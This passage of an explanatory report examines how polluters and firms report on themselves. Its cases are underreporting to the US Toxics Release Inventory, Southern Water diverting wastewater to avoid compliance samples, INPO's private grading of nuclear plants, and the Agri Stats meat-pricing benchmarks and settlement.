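The results may not apply nationally, because Massachusetts plants are small, with average reported releases about a seventh of those elsewhere. A change to the federal rules for lead gives some national evidence. When EPA cut the threshold to 100 pounds in 2001, the number of sites reporting lead rose from 1,997 to 8,444. The newly reporting sites added 33.5 million pounds, or about 9% of the previous year's total. Before the change, the register had therefore been missing about three-quarters of the sites, though it already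 included most of the lead.

It is unclear whether plants drop out on purpose. Those close to the threshold were more likely to fall below it, which is consistent with deliberate avoidance, but ordinary changes in business would also take some of them below it. Avoidance is easier than under the British pay gap rules, where an employer would have to employ fewer people. A plant can order less solvent, or replace it with an unlisted chemical that may be no safer.

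Setting a lower threshold for leaving the scheme than for entering it, as Australia does for employers, would remove part of the problem. If a plant that had reached the 10,000-pound threshold had to keep reporting until its use fell below 8,000 pounds, plant B would still be in the figures.

### Measuring part of what companies estimate

The strongest check so far comes from monitors that EPA required companies to install around the perimeters of their sites. The monitors test the emissions estimates that companies give the government in general, not only those in the inventory, but companies use much the same methods for both.

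About a decade ago EPA required oil refineries to measure benzene at their fences and to act when the level passed a set limit. One refinery in New Mexico measured more than 100 times the concentration that EPA had predicted from the refinery's reports. Benzene levels around refineries then fell quickly, and by 2022 the New Mexico refinery met the standard. The limit presumably caused much of this drop, but EPA could not have enforced it with only the refineries' own estimates as evidence.

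EPA later made 20 other plants install temporary monitors, and Song compared the readings with the levels EPA had calculated from the plants' own figures. The measured level was higher in 36 of 37 comparisons. At Clairton, benzene was 37 times the calculated level. At a Dow chemical plant in Plaquemine, Louisiana, vinyl chloride was 156 times the calculated level and ethylene dichloride 1,033 times.

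EPA told Song that it had not determined the cause of the discrepancy. The predictions also depend on a model of how wind spreads the gases, which could be wrong, and other factories near the Dow plant may have added to its readings. But random modelling errors would put some readings well below the predictions, and that happened only once. Cary Secrest, a former EPA inspector, told Song that companies were probably not underestimating deliberately and that accurate figures were impossible without measurement. If that is right, heavier penalties for false reports would achieve little, because the people who sign the reports believe they are accurate.

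A regulator can check estimates like these without measuring every pollutant. Benzene often leaks together with other pollutants, so EPA expected that curbing benzene at coke plants would reduce the others too. For the same reason, a benzene reading 37 times the prediction casts doubt on the estimates for everything else that escapes through the same doors and seals. The check needs some independence from the company, because companies can falsify measurements as well as estimates, as English water company staff did with sewage samples.

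### The inventory in 2025 and 2026

The inventory is growing. Since 2020, Congress has required EPA to add new PFAS, a family of man-made chemicals that break down very slowly. EPA added nine in 2025, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Adds PFHxS-Na to Toxics Release Inventory* (2026). It added another in February 2026, bringing the number of listed PFAS to 206, according to EHS Today's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency on PFAS Pollution* (2026). Sites that handle more than 100 pounds of the latest addition must file their first reports by 1 July 2027. Since the 2024 reporting year, sites have also had to count PFAS that make up only a tiny share of a mixture, which they could previously ignore.

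The independent check is shrinking. In 2024 EPA adopted rules that would have made more than 130 chemical plants, coke plants and steel mills install permanent monitors at their fences. In March 2025, under President Trump, it announced that it would reconsider them. By that October Trump had exempted about 50 chemical plants for two years. *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled* (Gardiner, 2026) reports that the number has since reached "scores" and that the administration is rewriting the chemical plant rule. The exempt sites include Dow's plant at Plaquemine.

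## Water companies in England: few firms that monitor themselves

Measured pollution figures are usually better than estimates, but they can be just as misleading if the polluter controls the measuring. Nine companies handle nearly all of England's sewage, each with a monopoly in its own region. According to Ofwat (2019), the industry's price regulator, these companies have taken the official samples of their own treated wastewater since 2009, an arrangement called operator self-monitoring. The Environment Agency, which enforces pollution law, uses the samples and other company reports to rate each company from one to four stars every year. There are few companies to compare, and outsiders can't easily check what they report, two problems that the pay gap rules mostly avoid.

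### From seven indicators to one rating

According to the Environment Agency's *Water and sewerage companies in England* (2025), the ratings for 2024 combine seven indicators. The Agency marks each one green if the company is on target, amber if it is below target and red if it is far below, then converts the colours into a star rating.

| Indicator | Severn Trent | Wessex | Northumbrian |
|---|---|---|---|
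| Pollution incidents from sewers and sewage works | Amber | Red | Red |
| Serious pollution incidents | Green | Green | Green |
| Share of incidents the company reported itself | Green | Green | Green |
| Treatment works within their pollution limits | Green | Green | Red |
| Promised environmental schemes finished on time | Green | Green | Green |
| Safe use or disposal of sewage sludge | Green | Green | Green |
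| Enough water to meet demand | Green | Green | Amber |
| Stars | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Severn Trent got the top rating despite an amber. Wessex Water had no serious incidents and six greens, but one red left it with two stars. The red was for incidents per 10,000 km of sewer, a rate that allows for larger companies having more pipes. Wessex had four stars the year before, and may have fallen partly because the Agency tightened the target for this indicator.

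Southern Water also got two stars for 2024. It had 15 serious incidents, red ratings on both incident counts, and amber ratings for self-reporting and late schemes. A two-star rating therefore doesn't show whether a company had one bad result or several.

The companies supply most of the evidence. They reported 85% of the 2024 incidents themselves, they take the samples at their treatment works, and the Agency relies on their data for sludge.

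### Why regulators compare monopolies

A family in Kent can't change sewage company, however poor Southern's rating is. Ofwat therefore decides every five years how much each company may charge. If Ofwat set prices to match each company's own costs, a company that cut its costs would have to cut its prices by the same amount and would gain nothing.

The economist Andrei Shleifer proposed a way round this in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). The regulator sets each firm's price at the average cost of all the other firms. With five firms, the first one's price is p₁ = (c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅) / 4, where c₂ to c₅ are the other firms' costs. A firm's own cost does not affect its price, so the firm keeps every pound it saves.

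| Company | Yearly cost per household | Allowed price | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £300 | £350 | +£50 |
| B | £320 | £345 | +£25 |
| C | £340 | £340 | £0 |
| D | £360 | £335 | −£25 |
| E | £380 | £330 | −£50 |

If A cuts its cost to £290, its price stays at £350 and its profit rises to £60. E loses £50 on every household until it catches up with the others. The method assumes the companies are alike, or that the regulator can adjust for differences such as hilly ground and old sewers. It also fails if the companies all let their costs rise together, which nine firms could arrange more easily than 9,000.

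Now suppose E buys A, and the merged company reports a single cost of £340. The averages hardly change. D's price, for example, falls from £335 to £333. But the lowest cost the regulator can see rises from £300 to £320, because A no longer reports its own. If the regulator bases its targets on the best performer, the customers of B, C and D will each pay £20 a year more. With a million households in each region, that is £60 million a year. An unusual result also has more effect, since a £60 jump in one company's costs moves an average of four companies by £15 and an average of three by £20.

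Under the Water Industry Act 1991, the competition authority reviews mergers between large water companies partly to judge whether they would make it harder for Ofwat to compare the companies that remain. In 1996 the government blocked bids by Wessex and Severn Trent for South West Water after the competition authority of the time objected that a merger would leave Ofwat with one fewer company to compare. A 2014 law lets the authority approve a merger if the benefits to customers outweigh the harm to Ofwat's comparisons.

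The rule may have left people in Devon and Cornwall worse off. The Environment Agency's *Environmental performance assessment (EPA) star ratings 2011 to 2024* (2025) gives Severn Trent four stars for every year since 2019, while South West Water has never had more than two. Nobody can know whether Severn Trent would have run the region better, but keeping a company independent so that others can learn from the comparison serves its own customers badly if it stays at the bottom.

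Ofwat also sets financial incentives based on some of the Agency's indicators. Between 2015 and 2020, Southern faced a penalty of £16.8 million for any year in which treatment works serving 0.2% of its region's population broke their limits, so a few bad samples at one small works could cost it millions.

### How Southern Water avoided its samples

Southern has 365 treatment works, about 300 of which have numerical limits on what they may discharge. A works fails for the year if too many of its samples exceed the limits. Small works sometimes have no wastewater flowing when the sampler arrives, for example outside the morning and evening peaks. The Environment Agency's guidance counted a visit with no flow as a pass and did not require a repeat visit. A second sampling programme, which came from European law, required the sample to be rescheduled.

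Suppose a treatment works is allowed two bad samples a year and fails on the third. It has already had two, and its equipment is malfunctioning. If the outlet is dry on the next sampling day, the works gets a pass instead of a third bad sample.

Ofwat found that, between 2010 and 2017, Southern Water's staff stopped wastewater from reaching the sampling point when samples were due. The sampling dates should have been confidential, but lists of the next expected samples circulated among the people who ran the works. Staff then took the wastewater to another site in tankers or pumped treated water back round the works. They discussed the methods openly by email, senior managers knew, and some employees felt under pressure to take part.

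Southern later reviewed all 584 visits in those eight years that had found no flow. It judged that the lack of flow was very probably artificial in 99 cases and probably artificial in another 71, which together made up 29% of the visits. It had reported that 5 of 298 works failed in 2013–14, but the corrected figure was 11 or 12. For 2015–16 it had reported 2 failures among 293 works, when the correct figure was 6, and had told customers that its performance was the best in its history.

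The Environment Agency's published table still gives Southern three stars for each year from 2015 to 2017, the best ratings it has ever had. The avoided samples affected only one of the indicators, so it is unclear how many stars an honest company would have got.

Nobody outside Southern discovered the practice from the data. By December 2016 the Environment Agency was investigating problems with the company's compliance figures, and it alerted Ofwat, which demanded internal documents in June 2017. Southern found the emails that November while collecting material for Ofwat, and told the regulator in March 2018. Its lawyers searched about 3 million emails and attachments.

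Comparing each dry visit with the flow meter and tanker records for the surrounding days, as Southern did afterwards, would have been a better check than the digit test that researchers applied to American factories' reports. The digit test would not have helped, because Southern's staff had no need to invent numbers. Making every company take a replacement sample on a date it couldn't predict would have been an even cheaper safeguard.

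### What Southern paid

Ofwat estimated that Southern had avoided £75 million in penalties. In October 2019 it set a fine of £37.7 million, or 6.7% of the turnover of Southern's wastewater business, against a legal maximum of 10%. The Treasury received only £3 million of this, because Southern agreed to compensate customers instead. Southern promised them £31.7 million in rebates and the early return of the avoided penalties, and Ofwat valued the early return at another £3 million. The avoided penalties had grown to £91.2 million because of the delay, so with the rebates customers were due about £123 million over five years.

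Leaving aside the adjustment for delay, Southern gave back its £75 million and paid a further £37.7 million. A company that gains £75 million if undetected and loses £37.7 million if caught will come out ahead on average unless the chance of detection is above two-thirds. Southern's managers could not have known these sums in advance, and they also risked prosecution and their careers. But the practice went on for eight years, so they can't have thought detection very likely.

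Southern Water's better-known fine, £90 million in July 2021, was for illegal sewage discharges. The Environment Agency was investigating the avoided samples separately. According to the sentencing judge, Johnson (2021), in *Environment Agency v Southern Water Services Limited*, the company discharged untreated sewage 6,971 times from 17 sites between 2010 and 2015. The total volume was probably 16 to 21 billion litres.

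At Eastchurch in Kent, a board across the inlet limited the works to treating perhaps 100 to 130 litres a second, though its permit required 219. The excess went into storm tanks, which overflowed into the environment 257 times in six years. The site consistently reported no spills to the Agency.

Johnson began with £6 million for each of 16 treatment works and £3 million for a single incident elsewhere. He added £36 million for what Southern had gained, mainly income for treating sewage that it had not treated, then took off a third because the company pleaded guilty, which left a fine of £90 million. Earlier fines of £200,000, £500,000 and £2 million had made no visible difference. The £90 million was nearly 60% of the £153 million that courts fined the nine companies between 2015 and August 2025.

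The judge also found that Southern had concentrated on the measures that increased its income. One manager said that "end of pipe compliance", meaning the quality of the water after treatment, had "always been king". Sewage that overflowed before treatment never reached the sampling point, so it could not affect that result. Southern therefore neglected the overflows, and it also cheated when measuring the treated water.

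Southern Water's offences continued after the 2019 settlement. In July 2026 the same judge sentenced the company for 13 more offences at two pumping stations between 2019 and 2021 (Johnson 2026, *Environment Agency v Southern Water*). The fine was £7.1 million, according to the government's notice, *Southern Water fined £7.1 million for sewage pollution*. Southern had assured a court in 2016 that staff would be at the Margate station day and night, but withdrew them in 2018.

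### Checks that depend less on the companies

The newest data come from monitors on storm overflows, the pipes that release sewage mixed with rainwater when the system is full. Companies had to fit monitors to all their overflows by December 2023. In 2024 the monitors recorded 450,398 spills lasting a total of 3.6 million hours. The share of overflows whose monitor worked at least 90% of the time ranged from 85.0% at Southern to 96.1% at Wessex.

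The companies run these monitors too, but they work all year, so staff have no sampling date to prepare for. The monitors record when an overflow runs and for how long, but not how much sewage comes out or what harm it does. A monitor that breaks down in a storm will also miss the spills that people most want to know about.

Rating the seriousness of an incident takes judgement, and the rating depends partly on how quickly someone investigates. After a spill at Margate in July 2019, Southern took 32 hours to notify the Agency properly. Two tides had passed by then, which made the harm hard to assess. The Agency classed another spill, in August 2020, as minor based on incomplete information. It later said that the full facts might have led it to class the spill as "significant", which would have counted as serious.

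This problem extends beyond Southern. Companies took about 25 hours on average to report incidents, according to figures from the campaign group Surfers Against Sewage in *Environment Agency accused of 'lip-service' on sewage crisis*, by the British radio station LBC. LBC also reported that 2,002 incidents in 2025 first appeared to be serious, but the Agency finally classed only 78 that way and downgraded 1,449 without a visit. The Agency says it tends to overestimate seriousness at first, which is sensible when deciding where to send people. But outsiders cannot tell how many of those 1,449 were minor, and late reporting makes a visit less worthwhile.

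In July 2025 the Independent Water Commission, a government-appointed review led by the former central banker Jon Cunliffe, recommended replacing Ofwat with a single regulator that would also supervise the companies' environmental performance. The government agreed, and promised to replace operator self-monitoring with a more transparent system that it called open monitoring. *Water Company Performance Reports* (Hardy, 2025), a statement to Parliament by the water minister, described the joint publication of the regulators' results as a first step towards the merger. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to *England's water companies post worst environmental score on record* (Cook).

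A single regulator could more easily notice a company that reported one thing to the people who set its prices and another to the people who inspect its works. It would not have stopped Southern's cheating with tankers, since Southern gave both regulators the same false information. Open monitoring will stop that kind of cheating only if a permanent instrument or somebody outside the company takes the samples, because publishing more data from the same sampling system would only give the public the false figures sooner.

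### Whether the ratings changed conduct

The table shows the stars for selected years. The 2025 stars, published in October 2026, are deduced from the total and the list of the lowest-rated companies in the Environment Agency's *Regulators publish first joint report on water industry performance* and LBC's *'People are sick of excuses'*.

| Company | 2011 | 2017 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
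| Severn Trent | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wessex | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| United Utilities | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Northumbrian | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Anglian | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Yorkshire | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Thames | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Southern | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| South West | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total out of 36 | 23 | 28 | 30 | 25 | 19 | 16 |

The totals exaggerate the decline because the Agency has repeatedly tightened its criteria. When it rescored all the years under the 2024 rules, the total rose from 11 stars in 2011 to 25 in 2023, then fell to 19. Serious incidents fell from 115 in 2011 to 47 in 2023, and the number of treatment works that broke their limits fell from 96 to 45.

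Most of that improvement came in the first few years. Serious incidents fell to 59 by 2015 and then stayed between 44 and 62 until 2023. The early fall is consistent with publicity pushing companies to fix the easiest problems, but Ofwat's financial penalties applied in the same period, and new sentencing guidelines took effect in July 2014. Every large company got a rating from the start, so researchers have no unrated companies to compare them with.

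Total incidents rose from 1,883 in 2021 to 2,801 in 2024, and the share that companies reported themselves rose from 77% to 85%. This means outsiders were the first to report about 430 incidents in 2021 and 420 in 2024, so companies' own reports account for the whole increase. Companies may have polluted more, or their new monitors and alarms may have caught spills that previously went unrecorded. Better reporting can therefore lower a company's star rating.

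Serious incidents rose from 47 in 2023 to 75 in 2024. Better reporting can't explain the rise, because the number that companies did not report themselves also went up, from about 12 to 28. The Agency partly blames the weather, because 2024 was very wet. But 2025 was drier and overflows ran for 48% fewer hours. Serious incidents still fell only to 74, according to UA.News' *Eight water companies in England receive low environmental ratings*, which summarises a Guardian report.

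South West Water is the clearest evidence against the idea that the ratings put pressure on companies to improve. The Agency gave it a red for total incidents in each of the first 14 years, and its rating never rose above two stars. LBC's *Pennon recognises prior 'lack of accountability' after poor environment score* reports that its owner, Pennon, partly blamed the latest one-star result on a previous "lack of focus and accountability". The low-scoring hospitals in Wisconsin acted on a public rating without losing any patients, so a lack of competition can't fully explain South West Water's record. Cost is probably one difference. A maternity ward can change how it treats bleeding fairly quickly, whereas a water company may have to replace pumps and sewers over many years, with money that Ofwat must let it collect from customers.

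Ministers have added a more direct incentive. Under rules that took effect in 2025, a one-star rating or a single incident in the most serious category automatically blocks executives' bonuses, according to the Environment Agency's *Environment Secretary commits to take further action against water bosses over pollution*. Six chief executives lost their bonuses based on the 2025 results. Yorkshire Water's chief executive stepped down the day after the company's downgrade, as LBC's *Yorkshire Water boss steps down after firm given one-star environmental rating* reports. The company did not link the two events, and it must have planned the change before the ratings were published, because a successor was ready to start the following week. It is too early to tell from the ratings whether the bonus rules work.

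The next results will be harder to compare with these. From the 2026 data onwards, the Agency is replacing the stars with a scale from 1 (failing) to 5 (excellent), according to its *Rating system*. Spills on dry days that the overflow monitors detect will count as pollution incidents, which will raise the totals. The Agency's *Definitions of the live EPA metrics* explains that, for this reason, total incidents will be published but left out of the rating for the first few years. That is fair to companies whose figures rise because they measure more, but it also removes the indicator on which seven of the nine companies got a red in 2024, including Wessex, which had no other reds.

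The bonus rules also make each classification more important, because a chief executive's bonus can now depend on whether an Agency officer puts a spill in the first category or the second. The officer may have to decide a day after the tide has washed the evidence away, relying on what the company reported.

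## Private benchmarks among few firms: nuclear plants and meat producers

In Wisconsin, hospitals with private ratings did much less to improve than hospitals whose ratings appeared in the newspaper. American nuclear operators also get private ratings, which have a far better reputation. Private rankings of American meat processors seem to have had strong effects too, but the government says they mainly made meat more expensive. Both systems had few members, who could usually tell which companies they were being compared with.

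### How the nuclear institute grades a plant

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended strict government standards but also told the industry to set and police standards of its own. In December 1979, two months after the commission reported, the nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body whose directors are mostly its members' chief executives. Every company that runs commercial reactors in the United States has belonged to it from the start, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). In 2010, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

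*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the national commission's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, examines the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for offshore drilling and describes how its inspections work. About 20 people inspect each site every two years. A third are INPO staff, a third are on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies for a single visit. They spend two weeks analysing the site's data, two weeks at the site, and a week or two writing up and reviewing their findings. The plant must respond with the fixes it plans, and later teams check whether the fixes worked.

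INPO grades each site from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). The grade is a judgement, the kind of item that outsiders find hardest to check. INPO addresses this by sending people who run similar plants and giving them full access, so a chief executive who disputes a grade has to argue with peers who know the work.

Every November, the president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) meets privately with the chief executives and shows them the grade of every site. Around 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1, the best grade, another 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. A chief executive with a 4 had to explain it to the others in the meeting. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and no site had received that grade since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, INPO announced only the sites with a 1. The Australian benchmark, by contrast, never identifies an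 employer's peers.

INPO may have changed some of these details since. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, described a newer layer of monitoring in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). All its stations had begun reporting the same data about three years earlier, and managers can compare their reactors with the rest of the industry online. INPO sorts the stations into four groups by how closely it needs to watch them. Just under 70% are in the group that needs the least attention, and INPO wants 90% there by 2030.

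### Why the operators submitted to it

The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, sums up the usual explanation for why nuclear companies cooperated. Officials told Rees that before Three Mile Island each company behaved like an "island unto itself". The accident showed the companies that one badly run plant could ruin the prospects of all the others. Rees, whom the oil spill commission quotes, concluded that the industry came together partly in response to "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

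A nuclear company with excellent plants can lose its business because of another company's accident, so the chief executives in the room have a reason to press the one whose plant got a 4, and also to help. The oil spill commission found that they sometimes lent staff to a struggling plant. A hospital in Madison, by contrast, doesn't suffer when another hospital gets a bad rating, and might even gain patients.

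Operators also have a financial reason to take part. They insure their plants against damage, decontamination costs and lost production through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they jointly own. The insurer charges lower premiums to sites with top INPO grades, which its staff can view at INPO's office but don't get copies of. It also expects every operator to belong to INPO or prove that it has equally good oversight, and no operator has ever tried the second option.

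INPO established its authority at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, didn't respond well enough, so INPO scheduled more visits and sent sterner letters. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, ordered the plant to shut down. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's concerns prompted the order. An industry panel that INPO convened then condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

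Private pressure alone did not fix the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in more than two years, and the executives left only after the regulator had closed it. The case is still usually cited as an example of how much power the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has.

### Whether the plants became safer because of it

American nuclear plants became much safer after 1979. INPO reports that in the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. INPO has an interest in showing improvement, but operators must report automatic shutdowns to the NRC, which publishes the reports, so the improvement is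 not in serious doubt.

INPO's contribution is much harder to work out. Every operator joined at the start, so there are no plants outside the scheme to compare with. Researchers have the same problem with the English water ratings. The government regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. They would have wanted fewer shutdowns anyway, because a plant that isn't running earns nothing.

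INPO's grades over time don't help show whether grading made plants improve, because INPO raised its standards over the years and the number of plants with a 1 or 2 stayed roughly the same. A researcher with all the grades could check whether plants improved faster after a bad grade than similar plants that had narrowly avoided one. That would be a much better test than the long-run trend, but INPO doesn't release the grades.

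INPO has also missed problems. It had been inspecting American plants for over 20 years when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's steel lid. INPO blamed the plant's safety culture, called the episode a defining moment for the industry, and had every plant discuss it as a case study. The regulator's inspectors had also failed to catch the corrosion.

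The biggest reason for caution about INPO as a model is that nobody has seen how it would work without the regulator, the NRC. The NRC licenses and inspects reactors, fines operators and can shut plants down. It also publishes its own ratings, in five categories, so operators have a public scorecard as well as a private one. For 2025 it put 5 of the country's 95 reactors in the second category, which brings extra inspections (Davies 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*).

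When political opposition blocked government rules on coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations, the power companies adopted a voluntary plan to manage it and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. This is only one case, and the companies had no equivalent of INPO's inspections or its November meeting, but it suggests that an industry's willingness to police itself depends heavily on what the government will do if it doesn't.

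### Secrecy and the court ruling

INPO and its members keep the inspection reports confidential, mainly so that plant staff will speak freely, but this prevents the public from seeing what the inspectors found. Public Citizen, a consumer campaign group, once obtained 56 INPO reports and compared them with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. The group concluded that the NRC had failed to address problems INPO had raised in all eight areas the group examined (Energy Daily, *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*). The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the companies it inspects fund it.

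The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined whether the NRC was relying on INPO. It reported in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that the NRC still did its own inspections. The NRC's inspector at each site had to read INPO's report on the plant but could not keep a copy or use it as a basis for regulatory action.

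GAO did find that private warnings from INPO had sometimes replaced public ones from the NRC. The NRC publishes notices that warn all operators about safety problems, about 90 a year at the time. Over two years it had dropped about 12 notices because INPO had already warned its members privately. One concerned badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already sent a warning.

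Public Citizen's nuclear project, Critical Mass, also tried to get INPO's papers from the NRC under the Freedom of Information Act. Judging by the regulator's reply to the group, NRC (1982), the papers were reports on events at plants and did not include the grades. The reports relied on candid comments from plant employees, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). In August 1992 a federal appeals court ruled against Critical Mass by seven votes to four, holding that the government may withhold business information if a company volunteered it and doesn't normally make it public.

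That rule didn't help companies that were legally required to report. In 2019, the Supreme Court replaced the old tests in a case about food stamps. According to Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4*, the Court held that business information is confidential at least where the owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The new test doesn't depend on whether the company volunteered the information, so a regulator running a mandatory scheme is now in a better position to promise confidentiality.

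### Agri Stats and the price of chicken

Agri Stats, an Indiana company, ran a private benchmark for chicken, pork and turkey processors. Its members sold more than 90% of US chicken and turkey and 80% of US pork, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026). The US government sued Agri Stats in September 2023, alleging that it helped these processors charge more. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) sets out the case.

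The Agri Stats benchmark was well designed. The company took figures on prices, output, costs and profit margins directly from processors' accounting systems, audited them and standardised them. Processors usually had to submit data for all their plants, so they couldn't leave out those that performed badly. Members got some reports weekly, with data 6 to 13 days old, and others monthly.

The sales reports compared very similar products, such as boneless chicken breast of a given weight and packaging. A processor could see how its price compared with the national average, where it ranked (fifth out of six, for example), and how much more money it would make at the average price. Some categories had only two participants. Agri Stats also sent consultants to point out products and customers for which the processor should consider raising prices. It refused to sell the reports to grocery stores,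 restaurants or farmers.

The Justice Department says that Agri Stats usually identified every company and plant in its reports to processors, although the benchmark is sometimes described as anonymous.

The government's economist, Marc Rysman, found that after reading a sales report, processors were nearly twice as likely to raise the price of a product that looked too cheap as to lower the price of one that looked too expensive. In a competitive market the two should happen about equally often. Some imbalance would be normal when costs are rising generally, so the result depends on how well the analysis accounted for that.

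Rysman also found that prices fell by up to 14.7% for pork and up to 13.6% for turkey, after allowing for other influences, once Agri Stats suspended its reports on them because of private lawsuits. Bacon prices rose by over 20% after Agri Stats began reporting on bacon and fell by about 8.6% after it stopped. The bacon result is more persuasive because it covers both the start and the end of reporting. For pork and turkey, processors that buyers were suing for collusion might have become more careful about their prices even if the reports had continued.

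Agri Stats denied breaking the law. Its president told AP (*Trump administration settles meatpacking antitrust case*, 2026) that its data had made the chicken industry more efficient and chicken more affordable. The Justice Department accepts that shared data can help inefficient firms catch up, but argues that it can also discourage innovation, because competitors will quickly copy any improvement.

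### What a member can learn from an average

Removing the names would not have solved the problem. Suppose six processors sell the same cut of chicken and a report gives only their average price, $2.50 a pound. The six prices must add up to $15.00, so a processor that charges $2.20 can work out that the other five add up to $12.80, an average of $2.56. In general, a firm can find the others' total by multiplying the average by the number of firms and subtracting its own figure.

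This doesn't yet reveal any single competitor's price, but next month's report helps. Suppose the average falls to $2.45 and the processor hasn't changed its own price. The other five prices now add up to $12.50, 30 cents less than before. If customers tell the processor that four of the five competitors haven't changed their prices, the fifth must have cut its price by 30 cents.

That matters because sellers that keep prices high, whether by agreement or by habit, must be able to notice when one of them cuts its price. A seller has little to gain from a price cut if it expects its competitors to spot it within weeks and match it. With 60 processors, the same 30-cent cut would move the average by half a cent, which nobody would notice.

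Including several firms isn't enough to hide each one's costs if one firm is much bigger than the rest. Suppose three processors supply 70%, 20% and 10% of the meat in a report, at costs of $1.00, $0.90 and $0.80 a pound. The average, weighted by output, is $0.96. The middle firm can subtract its own contribution to find the other two firms' average cost, (0.96 − 0.2 × 0.90) / 0.8 = $0.975, which is within 2.5 cents of the largest firm's true cost.

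The same subtraction works on any average or total for a small group, including some of the anonymised incident summaries that California's AI law provides for. It can be harmless or serious depending on the kind of data, so competition lawyers consider what the figures describe as well as how many firms they cover.

### The settlement

In April 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case. It had scheduled a trial for 18 May, but the Justice Department and six states filed a settlement on 7 May, and the court gave its final approval in September (Clough, 2026, *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement*). Agri Stats admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay the states $350,000 (Mondaq, 2026, *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant*).

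Agri Stats must stop selling its sales reports. It may still publish averages for costs and production, but it can't rank members, name them or reveal how many are in a report. A figure that covers at least half of the sales of one type of meat must include at least three processors, none supplying more than 70% of the data. The data must be at least 45 days old on average, and 90 days old if they reflect decisions about production. Agri Stats must offer most of its reports to buyers on fair terms, and a monitor will check its compliance for seven years.

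Critics think the deal is far too weak. Basel Musharbash, an antitrust lawyer quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stinks of Rotting Meat'*, said it legalises price-fixing as long as the big retailers can join in. That seems exaggerated, since the most damaging reports have to end. But the limits on the remaining figures are loose. The three processors in the cost example would satisfy them, and large processors can probably guess who is in a report even though members will no longer be told.

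The settlement also meant that Rysman's estimates were never tested by cross-examination at trial. Buyers' private lawsuits continued alongside the government's, and in August 2026 consumers asked a court to approve their own settlement with Agri Stats (Martin 2026, *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms*).

### The usual safeguards and the end of the safe harbour

In its 1996 policy statements on health care, the US government promised not to challenge surveys of prices and costs that met certain tests. These tests were fairly clear, and for many years American companies in other industries also used them as a guide to sharing data.

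| | Health care safe harbour, 1996 to 2023 | Agri Stats' remaining averages, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the exchange | An outside body | Agri Stats, under a monitor |
| Fewest firms behind a figure | 5 | 3 |
| Largest share from one firm | 25% | 70% |
| Age of the data | Over 3 months | 45 days on average, 90 for production decisions |

The six processors in the price example would have passed the tests on number and share if they were of similar size, but a weekly report would have failed the test on age because its data would be too recent.

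The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission, the other national competition agency, did so in July. Justice Department officials argued that modern software can extract useful signals from data that used to count as old or safely averaged. The technical point is fair, since a program can combine each month's average with many other sources, but the withdrawal left companies without a fixed standard. The limits in the Agri Stats settlement bind only Agri Stats, and they are looser than the old safe harbour because they were negotiated.

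The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, have no numerical safe harbour either. The assessment depends on whether the information is commercially sensitive, whether a reader could trace it to one company, how old it is for that particular market, and whether it is already public. Sharing future prices or production plans is among the most serious violations. Averages are much safer, unless the market has so few firms that even an average would show one of them undercutting the rest.

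### Why a safety grade is different from a price ranking

INPO's November meeting would fail almost every one of these tests. It has 20 or 30 members, INPO names them all, and the grades are current. It differs from the meat producers' benchmarking in what it compares.

| | INPO | Agri Stats before the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| What members compared | Safety and reliability | Prices, output, costs and margins |
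| Who checked the data | Visiting teams, mostly from the industry | Agri Stats' auditors |
| Could members identify each other? | Chief executives could | Usually |
| Who else saw the results | The insurer and, for inspection reports, the NRC's inspectors | Almost nobody |
| What the lowest-ranked tended to do | Fix the plant | Raise the price |

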